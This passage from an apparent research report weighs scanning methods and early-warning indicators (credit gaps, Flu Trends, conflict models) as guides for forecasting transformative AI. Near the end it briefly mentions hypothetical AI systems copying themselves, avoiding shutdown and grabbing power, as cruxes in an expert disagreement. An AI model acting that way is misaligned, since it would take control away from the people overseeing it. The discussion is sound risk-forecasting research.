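With 16 papers this comes to 1.1, and with 20 papers to 3.9. If the penalty is 2.3, the method reports a burst at 18 or more papers. A lower penalty would flag the word sooner, but it would also flag more words that soon fade.

A third approach is to predict which concepts researchers will combine. Science4Cast, a 2021 competition organised by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, gave competitors a network of about 64,000 concepts from some 143,000 AI papers. Two concepts were linked if they had appeared together in a paper, and competitors had to predict which unlinked pairs would become linked within three years. The best entries had an AUC of about 0.93, meaning that they ranked a pair that later became linked above one that did not about 93% of the time. Methods built on hand-picked features of the network, such as how many neighbours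 two concepts share, did better than neural networks that learned their own features.

A score of 0.93 is less useful for scanning than it looks. The 64,000 concepts form about two billion possible pairs, and even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about two million false leads. A correct prediction also means only that some paper will mention both concepts, and most such papers change nothing.

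*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) set a more demanding task using 98,000 recent AI papers. Given a new paper, a program had to rank earlier papers by how often later work would draw on both the new paper and the earlier one during the following eight months. The best program scored 0.19, which is roughly equivalent to getting two right answers in its top ten when there were ten to find. *PreScience* also tested simple methods of forecasting how the shares of 202 AI topics would change from one year to the next. The best accounted for 17% of the variation. A method based on citations got the ordering of topics roughly right but the size of the changes badly wrong.

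### Forecasting which fields will grow

IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for US intelligence, ran the Foresight Using Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme from 2011 to 2017. FUSE aimed to give analysts two to five years' notice of emerging technologies by analysing papers and patents in English and Chinese.

The FUSE teams struggled to define success. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) reports that they tried comparing their rankings with experts' opinions and with the later use of technical terms. Growth rates were unstable for topics with only a handful of papers, and the data used to train the forecasting systems included information from after the forecast date. Dewey Murdick, who co-wrote the paper, was the programme's founding manager.

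FUSE eventually adopted a measure from weather forecasting called the critical success index, which divides correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. About a third of the warnings that forecasters give three days before major storms are correct, and they miss about half the storms. That means two false alarms and one miss for every correct warning, which gives an index of 1/4, or 25%. Klavans and colleagues took 25% as the pass mark for forecasts of research three years ahead.

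To apply it, they sorted about 40 million papers into roughly 100,000 communities using the citations between them. A community counts as growing exceptionally if its share of all papers rises by at least 8% a year, measured from its previous peak. A community at its peak when the forecast is made must therefore increase its share by 26% in three years. One that peaked two years earlier must reach 47% above that peak, so merely recovering from a dip does not count as growth. The forecasts passed the 25% mark in six of nine broad fields, and in 10 of 11 disciplines within computing.

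CSET later put a related model into its Map of Science, a public website that now sorts the world's research into more than 91,000 clusters. The model did much worse in use. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that only about 10% of the clusters it flagged went on to grow exceptionally. The critical success index can never be higher than that share, so the model's score was far below 25%. The clusters and models differed from those in the 2020 study, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted publishing, but the gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that have only passed tests on past data.

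ETO also reports that somewhat under 9% of all clusters grow exceptionally. If the share was close to 9% when the old model made its forecasts, its flags had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so picking clusters at random would have worked nearly as well.

A neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster has replaced the old model. ETO reports large gains in accuracy, but it tested the network on held-out clusters from 2015 to 2022, the same years as the training data. A model can pass such a test without being able to predict later years. One cluster the network flags is about vision-language models for controlling robots. The July 2026 update uses papers through 2025 to forecast 2026 to 2028, so half of the first year had passed when the forecast came out.

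### When would software have noticed the transformer?

Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. There seems to be no published test of when each scanning method would have detected the paper, but we can roughly estimate this from how the methods work.

Burst detection would have had trouble with the name "transformer", which already meant a piece of electrical equipment and, since 2015, a component of some image-recognition networks. A search limited to AI papers might have found a burst in 2018. Co-citation analysis would have needed a body of papers citing the new design, and most of the early ones were about translation, the task Google had built it for.

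A growth forecast would have had the same problem. Klavans and colleagues add each new paper to the cluster it cites most often. The transformer paper mainly cites work on translation and sequence processing, so it would have joined an existing cluster. ETO's *Documentation* cautions that the Map of Science does not record how clusters branch or merge.

If the Map had existed then, with its present timetable, the July 2018 update would have included only six months of follow-up work. The July 2019 update would have been the first to include OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both from 2018, which applied transformers to many language tasks. Mid-2019 is therefore a fair guess for the first useful flag, two years after the paper and more than three years before ChatGPT. That is a good lead time for a government. The flag would probably have been on language processing in general, and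 a person would have had to work out that one design was behind the growth. Specialists were much quicker, since OpenAI had built GPT on the transformer within a year of the paper.

The same update would also have picked up false leads. In October 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and two colleagues published a new version of an idea called capsule networks. Many papers on it followed over the next two years, and then interest faded. In mid-2019 a program counting papers would probably have detected two rising topics, with no way to tell from the counts which was the breakthrough.

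An invention like the transformer might never be published if it were made today. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's design and training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. As the leading companies publish less, citation data become less useful and scanners depend more on other evidence, such as job adverts and satellite images.

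### Language models as scanners

Language models can read far more than ten civil servants can. This helps because early signals often appear in reports, web pages and other material outside journals. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the quantity of this material as a challenge for health care scans. It is less clear whether the models can identify which items will matter.

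Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, tested this on 25 AI topics that had become well established by 2024. They searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for research directions that started out rare, kept growing, and in 2024 were at least 20% more frequent than at their earlier peak. Two researchers reviewed the 125 candidates that met these conditions and accepted 66 as genuine weak signals. Even with hindsight, nearly half of the candidates selected by rising frequency alone were false positives.

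Seven AI systems then had to name the weak signals for each topic, using only evidence from before 2024. The best system was DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, whose top ten suggestions covered 18.5% of the signals. It beat the newer GPT-5.4. One research agent covered 6.6% of the signals without searching and 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches, but only 10.4% with unlimited searches.

These scores are too low in one respect, because the answer key was incomplete. Two reviewers looked at 100 of the suggestions marked wrong, and one judged 57% of them to be plausible weak signals and the other 49%. But the scores overstate how well the systems would scan in practice, because Zhou and colleagues told them which topics would become important, and a real scanner has to find that out. Some of the models had also trained on text from after 2023 and may have remembered what happened.

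A high score can also mislead, because a forecast that almost any future would fulfil has little diagnosticity, however often it comes true. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue over roughly the next four months. They repeated this 624 times across 52 topics, with another language model as judge. Working from a short summary of the literature, the small open model Qwen2.5-14B had at least one idea come true 95% of the time, against 76% for GPT-4.1, but its ideas were vaguer. Across the models compared, 41% of the vaguest forecasts came true, against 21% of the most specific. Li and colleagues could not establish how much of Qwen's lead was due to vagueness.

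Models may also produce ideas that are too typical of a field. Ajith and colleagues used a system built around GPT-5 to write a year's worth of imaginary AI papers, which were less varied than the real papers from the same period. This is a serious fault for horizon scanning, which looks for developments that do not resemble the rest. The models in these tests are already behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Until someone shows that they do, it makes sense to use models to gather and group material, and to have people with different backgrounds read some of what the models discard.

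## How well do early-warning systems work for disease, finance and conflict?

Few horizon scanners have checked their results, partly because it takes years to learn which finds mattered. Economists, epidemiologists and conflict researchers can check their warnings more easily because banking crises, flu seasons and civil wars have happened often enough for them to count hits, misses and false alarms. Almost no such data exist for AI.

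### Thresholds for financial crises

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system, now known as the *signals approach*, after currency crises in Mexico and East Asia. Kaminsky and Reinhart soon extended it to banking crises. An economist takes a monthly series, such as a country's exports, and sets a threshold, for example the worst 10% of months in that country's history. Each month beyond the threshold counts as a signal. A signal is good if a currency crisis begins within the next 24 months, and a false alarm otherwise. Exports and the gap between the real exchange rate and its trend had among the best records.

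To choose the threshold, the economist tries several and compares their *noise-to-signal ratios*. Here are invented figures for 2,400 months in a group of countries, of which 240 fall in the two years before a crisis:

| Threshold | Signals in the 240 pre-crisis months | Signals in the 2,160 other months | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 (50%) | 432 (20%) | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
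| High | 60 (25%) | 108 (5%) | 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 |

The ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. Lower is better, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless. The high threshold scores best here, although it gives no signal in three-quarters of the months before a crisis. Minimising the ratio tends to favour thresholds that an indicator rarely crosses, because the formula has no separate penalty for missed crises. Later users therefore added a condition, such as catching at least two-thirds of crises.

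The system's first real test was the crises of 1997 and 1998. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an extended version did fairly well at anticipating some of them but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* summarizes later evaluations, which similarly found that the approach beats a random guess and helps identify vulnerable countries, but gives many false alarms and cannot predict when a crisis will come.

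### The credit gap

The best-known descendant of this work comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Its *credit-to-GDP gap* rests on a simple idea: when lending to households and companies grows much faster than the economy for several years, many of the loans will probably go bad. The gap is the ratio of that credit to GDP, minus the ratio's long-run trend. If *c* is the ratio in each quarter and *μ* is the trend, statisticians choose the trend that minimises

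Σ(*c*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*μ*ₜ₊₁ − *μ*ₜ) − (*μ*ₜ − *μ*ₜ₋₁)]²

The first term penalises deviations of the trend from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The BIS sets *λ* at 400,000, which makes the trend very smooth. It calculates each quarter's trend using only data up to that quarter, because a supervisor at the time would not have had later data.

*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann) tested the gap on 30 crises. The gap exceeded 9 percentage points at some point in the three years before 80% of them, with a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.26. This test is easier than the one in the table because a single quarter above the threshold counts as a hit. Also requiring a recent property boom cut the ratio to 0.21. As a rule of thumb, a crisis follows within three years of a breach about half the time.

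Many of the alarms counted as false were early, because the gap often crosses the threshold five to seven years before a crisis. Such an early warning is useful to a supervisor who can make banks safer over several years, but much less useful to an investor who has to decide when to sell.

The Basel III international banking rules use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should build up during a boom. The extra requirement begins at a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum at 10, so an error in the gap can change how much capital the guide recommends. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, recalculated the American gap as it would have looked at the time and compared it with the gap for the same quarters calculated from data through 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. They then counted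 a quarter as an alarm if its gap was in the top tenth of the record so far. The share of real-time alarms that were still alarms in the later data depended on how they estimated the trend, but it was at most 40%.

The false readings arose mainly because the trend is hard to estimate for the most recent quarters. Later corrections to the credit and GDP figures were small. When credit has just risen steeply, nobody can tell whether it is far above its trend or the trend itself has steepened. Several more years of data settle the question and change the estimated trend for the earlier quarters. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated that acting on the worst false reading could have cut American bank lending by up to 9%. Two of the three false readings they studied came in 2001, during a downturn, and in 2003, during a fragile recovery.

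Their test compares the early estimate with the later one but doesn't check whether a crisis followed, and the United States did have an enormous banking crisis a few years after the 2003 alarm. Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo (2021), in *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps*, tested the credit-to-GDP gap against 37 crises in 22 countries. The gap had an AUC of 0.86 with the trend estimated in hindsight and 0.73 with the trend estimated in real time, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Past errors in the trend were persistent enough to forecast, and correcting for them raised the real-time AUC to 0.77.

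A supervisor could not have achieved even the figure of 0.86 at the time, because it depends on a trend calculated with later data. The indicator partly reflects the crisis it is supposed to predict, since credit usually shrinks after a crisis, which lowers the trend and makes the preceding boom stand out more.

Better ways of calculating the credit gap have not improved crisis prediction much. *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* compared methods across 41 economies, and the best would help policymakers avoid about one wrong call in ten years. In *Mind the gap*, Di Casola, Mendicino and colleagues (2026) still describe the Basel version as the most widely used measure of credit imbalances. It is currently negative in most advanced economies, so it gives no warning there.

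### Flu in the search box and polio in the sewers

American health officials learn how much flu is circulating from doctors' reports, which take about two weeks to arrive. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which tried to shorten that delay by counting searches. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with just 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some unrelated terms will match by chance. Even if only one in a million did, there would be 50 of them.

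Lazer and colleagues call the first version of Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". The engineers noticed this problem because they had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter, but they couldn't remove every seasonal search. In 2009 a new flu strain spread outside the usual season, and Flu Trends missed it completely.

Google rebuilt the system that year, and it then overestimated flu instead. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2012–13 season it predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Alarming news coverage, which many people blamed, may have contributed, but a single season's panic cannot explain two years of errors. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's own search engine were responsible. In 2011 it began suggesting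 further searches to people who looked up flu, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes would increase flu searches even if flu itself did not increase. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but outsiders could not confirm it because Google never published the 45 search terms the system used.

Flu Trends was also less accurate than a simple projection from old CDC reports and the time of year, which was more damaging than the overshoot. The projection had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data was more accurate than Flu Trends. But combining Flu Trends with CDC data cut the error to 0.23, so the searches contained some information that the doctors' reports lacked. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

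Sewage has a much better causal link to disease, because infected people shed the virus itself. Jordan Peccia and colleagues at Yale measured coronavirus in the sewage sludge of New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020. Their measurements led hospital admissions by one to four days. They led positive tests by six to eight days when the tests were counted by the date officials reported them, but by at most two days when counted by the date of the swab. Faster reporting of test results would therefore have removed most of the lead over testing.

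For polio, testing sewage can give a much longer warning, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage when nobody in the country had fallen ill with it. The government gave most young children an additional oral vaccine, and no case of paralysis followed.

Neither searches nor sewage tests would have detected a disease that nobody had yet identified. To find such diseases, health agencies use *event-based surveillance*, in which people sift news reports, rumours and messages from doctors, much as horizon scanners do. ProMED, a service run by infectious-disease specialists, circulated a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, a month before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency.

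### Wars that continue and wars that begin

The US government set up what became the Political Instability Task Force in 1994 to forecast civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar upheavals. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its main model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They tested many variables but needed only four: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. Partial democracies split by bitter factions were at the greatest risk. The model correctly distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable about 80% of the time, two years ahead.

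That is impressive for four variables, but the researchers tested the model mainly on samples in which they had matched each unstable country with a few stable ones. In reality, stable countries outnumber unstable ones by much more. Suppose that three of 160 countries are heading for an upheaval, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those countries and 80% of the rest. It would flag about 34 countries, of which only two or three would have an upheaval. An analyst could use the list to decide which countries to read about, but it is too long to justify sending diplomats to every country on it.

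PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, and Uppsala University in Sweden run a more detailed system called ViEWS. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, it predicts every month how many people will die in conflicts involving a state, up to 36 months ahead. It covers whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares 55 kilometres across. The system correctly predicted 95% of the country-months in conflict, with 35% false positives, according to a profile published by OECD OPSI, an observatory of innovation in government.

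The 95% is less remarkable than it sounds, because most wars under way this month will still be under way next month. If 95 out of 100 country-months of conflict continue an existing war and five begin a new one, a rule that predicts whatever happened last month will get 95% of them right without anticipating any new war. PRIO's forecast for 2026 put the highest death tolls in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, where people were already fighting. The estimates of how many will die may still help aid agencies plan, but newspaper readers would already expect the places listed.

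Changes in conflict are harder to forecast than its continuation. Hegre et al. (2020) compared the forecasts that ViEWS had published since July 2018 with events up to December 2019, and found that the system performed well relative to its earlier tests. The paper's new forecasts for 2020 to 2022 correctly showed near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But they also showed some signs of falling risk in Mozambique, where insurgents captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia in August 2020 and attacked the town of Palma in March 2021.

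Past violence is the strongest predictor of future violence, so models do worst in countries that have long been at peace, which is where prevention would be most valuable. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, 2022) is named after this problem and finds that the changing mix of topics in newspapers gives some useful warning in such countries. But new wars are so rare there that most alarms will still be false.

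### A correct warning in Somalia

In August 2010 two famine-monitoring services, the US-funded FEWS NET and a UN unit for Somalia, began warning that the coming rains were likely to fail, and they did. In March 2011 FEWS NET warned that famine was possible if the next rains were poor too, and they were. The United Nations declared a famine on 20 July. A later study by Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that about 258,000 people died, half of them children under five. Deaths were already close to their peak when the UN declared the famine, and most of the aid money arrived after that.

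By the usual measures this was an excellent warning, because it was correct and specific and came eleven months ahead. Other problems hindered the response. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and had driven out many aid agencies, including the World Food Programme. The remaining agencies feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if any food reached the group. Donors also preferred to wait for certainty, but a formal declaration of famine is a lagging indicator, since it requires evidence that people are already dying in large numbers.

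When the rains failed again in 2016 and 2017, donors responded earlier and Somalia avoided a famine, although an estimated 45,000 people still died. Better access for aid agencies and the spread of mobile money also helped, but the outcome suggests that the failure of 2011 was not inevitable.

### With no past events to fit

Transformative AI has never happened, so nobody can choose a warning threshold for it by counting how many past cases the threshold would have caught, and any noise-to-signal ratio would be a guess. Even the record of banking crises is smaller than it seems. Aldasoro and colleagues had all four of their main indicators for only 19 crises, and 12 of those were part of the 2008 global crisis.

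AI developers and testers publish new scores every few months, so anyone who proposes an indicator of future scores can still test whether it beats a simple extension of last year's trend. Flu Trends failed an equivalent test years before its errors made headlines. Forecasters can also save a dated copy of each estimate before revising it. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen faster, but this change of slope comes at the very end of the series, where credit trends proved least reliable. A dated record will show how much of the change remains as new data arrive.

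When an indicator has no track record, the case for using it depends more on its causal link to the outcome. Israeli officials could act on poliovirus in sewage without first collecting data on 30 earlier outbreaks, because they knew how the virus had got there. The amount of research AI systems complete without help has a similarly direct connection to AI R&D automation. A benchmark chosen because it happened to track past progress is more like a Flu Trends search term. With hundreds of benchmarks and only a few dozen leading models, some benchmarks will fit by chance.

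Of the three fields, conflict forecasting has the least encouraging record for AI. A forecaster who expects next year to resemble this one will usually be right about both wars and technology, and so can score well. Transformative AI would be more like a war in a country that has always been at peace, so a good score is very little evidence that the forecaster would see it coming.

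## How can one choose signals that would change forecasts about AI?

There are no past cases of transformative AI to count, so people who draw up a watch list for it have to judge each candidate signal by its design. A good signal helps distinguish between rival futures, appears early enough to act on, and is visible to the person who has to act. It should also be hard to game, clearly defined, and different from the signals already on the list. Several well-known AI signals fail at least one of these tests.

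### Signals that fail

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse with a computer and a person and try to tell which is which. The bet became one of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, how a machine's success would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, they would multiply their estimate by 1.1. The outcome of the bet is therefore almost useless as a signal of extinction risk, though it may reveal a good deal about how well machines can converse.

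Economic statistics tend to arrive too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. By September 2026, the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had reached 94%, more than three years ahead of Todd's own forecast. GDP and employment still showed no large effect, so a government relying on those two figures would have had no warning of the change in capability.

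Some signals are visible only to the company that produces them. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open mathematics problems. The amount of help the model needed with each problem would be a useful signal, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them. Only OpenAI's staff can therefore track this signal across the whole set.

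Another popular forecasting question is whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to act as intended. This signal is extremely easy to game because OpenAI could settle the question with a press release.

Signals are hard to define clearly. One expert told McCaslin and colleagues to watch for "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had defined. People would disagree about whether a given system belonged in it, so the question writers asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. That question has a clear answer, but it measures Carlsmith's opinion rather than whether the system exists.

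Redundancy between two signals is easy to miss when they sound different. For example, one report might find that AI systems seek power, and another that they can build and deploy new AI systems unaided. The Forecasting Research Institute says these two signals are probably correlated, though it doesn't know how strongly. A forecaster who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if the signals were independent would overreact.

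### Canaries

In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone use "canaries" to mean research milestones that would make many later advances more likely. The name comes from the birds coal miners carried, which bad air would kill before it killed the miners. Cremer and Whittlestone reason that capabilities tend to arrive in sequence and that a few of them unlock many others. Multi-layered neural networks, for example, arguably led to fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

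Cremer and Whittlestone propose first interviewing experts to identify the milestones between today's AI and some event of interest, such as human-level AI. They suggest asking researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, because few researchers have any training in predicting how AI will reach human level. A group of experts then draws a map with an arrow from each milestone to every other milestone it would help bring about. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the "canaries", or early warning signs.

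For their pilot, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts, mostly in machine learning and computer science but also in fields such as animal cognition and philosophy. They asked, for example, what deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do. The answers produced 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map linking the milestones themselves, without the group of experts their method calls for, so the arrows represent their own hypotheses.

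Cremer and Whittlestone identified two canaries from the map. The first was *symbol-like representations*, the ability to turn messy input into separate, reusable concepts, which they thought would underpin abilities such as grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second was *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and revise it in a new setting, which they expected to make continual learning possible. The journal version, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), added a second case, about AI applications that could undermine democracy. It also argued that early warnings would give the public time to debate a technology before its effects became hard to reverse.

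Nobody appears to have revisited the map since, but it can be roughly checked. AI can now clearly do mathematical reasoning, which the pilot defined partly as the ability to develop and search for proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 while working with the company's internal models. AI systems had achieved fluent grammar years earlier. If the map is right, symbol-like representations must have come before both. But there is no agreed test for whether a network has them, so someone watching this canary would have seen the later milestones first.

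Readers could disagree about whether the flexible memory canary has died. AI systems can keep notes, search them and revise them during a long task, which fits the pilot's wording. But as far as is publicly known, the leading models still do not learn continually by updating their own networks as they work, which flexible memory was supposed to make possible.

The two canaries failed mainly because they were poorly defined and hard to observe, problems that people could have fixed in 2020. Cremer and Whittlestone recommended building benchmarks for canaries after identifying them. It would be safer to write the test when choosing the canary, and to drop any candidate that nobody can write a test for.

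### What a signal is worth

A list can also fill up with signals that would be dramatic but will almost certainly never appear. The *value of information* measures how far a forecaster should expect a signal to move a forecast, counting both the case where it appears and the case where it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues calculate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If *c* is the signal and *U* is the outcome of interest, the value is

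P(*c*) × D[P(*U* given *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × D[P(*U* given not *c*), P(*U*)]

where the distance between a new forecast *q* and an old forecast *p* is

D[*q*, *p*] = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

In the earlier signpost about pretraining loss, the forecast of fast progress was 10%, and the signal had a 0.8 probability of appearing if progress was fast and 0.2 if it was not. Its overall probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If the signal appears, the forecast rises to 31%, a distance of 0.237 bits. If it does not, the forecast falls to 3%, a distance of 0.058 bits. The signal's value is the average of these distances weighted by probability, 0.26 × 0.237 + 0.74 × 0.058, or about 0.105 bits. Statisticians call this the *mutual information*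 between the signal and the outcome.

Learning for certain whether fast progress was coming would provide 0.469 bits of information, the entropy of a 10% forecast. The signpost therefore resolves about 22% of the uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues mainly report this percentage, because someone who is already nearly certain has few bits left to gain.

A more dramatic signal might have a probability of 1% if fast progress is coming and 0.01% if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is 100, and seeing it would raise the forecast from 10% to 92%. But it would appear only about one time in 900, so its value is about 0.003 bits, roughly 1/36 of the signpost's. Adding a second signal as informative as the signpost, and independent of it given the outcome, would raise the total from 0.105 to 0.190 bits, while a signal that duplicated the signpost would add nothing.

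The formula does not account for lead time, however. A signal that appears the day before the event scores as well as one that appears five years earlier, so forecasters need to check lead time separately. They also need to check how visible the signal is and how easily it can be gamed.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test a way of finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in world population to below 5,000 people. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee chose one and gave a new estimate assuming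 it had happened. They repeated the exercise for later dates, producing a *conditional tree* in which each event changes the odds of what comes after it.

Despite the 10% rule, the interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than more likely but duller ones. A team of writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with exact conditions, sometimes loosening a threshold to make an event more probable. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the most promising questions went into a survey that allowed about 20 minutes for each.

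For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues picked ten AI questions from two forecasting platforms, mostly by how many people had taken part. The best questions from each source resolved the following shares of the superforecasters' uncertainty:

| Question | Source | Uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, movement or the internet | Interviews | 3.55% |
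| Deep learning earns very high revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces success in superintelligence alignment | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A machine passes the Turing test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. For later dates the factor was eleven, but that difference was not statistically significant.

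The factor of nine probably overstates the interviews' advantage. McCaslin and colleagues had already screened their own questions for informativeness, partly with the same eight superforecasters, whereas people on the platforms had chosen questions because they were interesting. A fairer comparison would use the best of 75 platform questions after the same screening. The averages also depend heavily on individual respondents. The question about people losing access to money and voting ranked first among those for 2030 in large part because of one person with a strong opinion, and at least one respondent in each group learned little or nothing from it.

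The screening also worked badly for experts. To check the procedure, McCaslin and colleagues included in the final survey a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which they had picked at random from the bottom half of the list. Experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the ranking may be luck, but a team with a small budget would benefit from sending a few rejected questions to the final round.

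Even whether a signal should raise or lower a forecast can be unclear. A reader asked why experts thought extinction would become more likely after an alarming incident, since the incident might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the incident involved losing access to services, which might not provoke much of a response. When asked about escalating incidents with deaths or heavy damage, a largely overlapping group said its estimate of extinction risk would fall. A watch list should therefore record whether each signal would raise or lower the forecast, and why.

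Building conditional trees takes a lot of labour, and AI systems could do some of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks each week, including how those risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but whether they can make good conditional forecasts is still an open question, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Checking will be slow, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true.

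### Can a signal settle a disagreement?

People who disagree about AI often say that the next few years will show who is right. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven of the 22 participants were concerned experts, who thought AI might well destroy or permanently cripple humanity by 2100, and the other eleven were sceptics, mainly superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

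The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe barely moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why they changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The organisers scored each crux by comparing the present disagreement with the disagreement they expected to remain once the question was answered, averaged over the possible answers. One of the best cruxes would remove about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

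Arithmetic helps to explain why the number is so small. A 20% forecast is odds of 1 to 4, and a 0.12% forecast is odds of about 1 to 832, so the concerned group's odds are about 208 times the sceptics'. If both groups see a signal and agree that its likelihood ratio is 10, the concerned group's forecast rises to 71% and the sceptics' to 1.2%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 208, and the gap in percentage points has more than tripled. A signal can bring their odds closer together only if they disagree about how strong it is, and they have to state that disagreement before the signal arrives.

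One strong crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself to other computers and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned participants would become less worried if years of further progress passed without one. Most of the other leading cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared more about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems grabbing power. Near-term economic effects, which take up much of the public debate, were not a strong crux for either group.

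The groups' headline forecasts understate how much they agreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle this disagreement.

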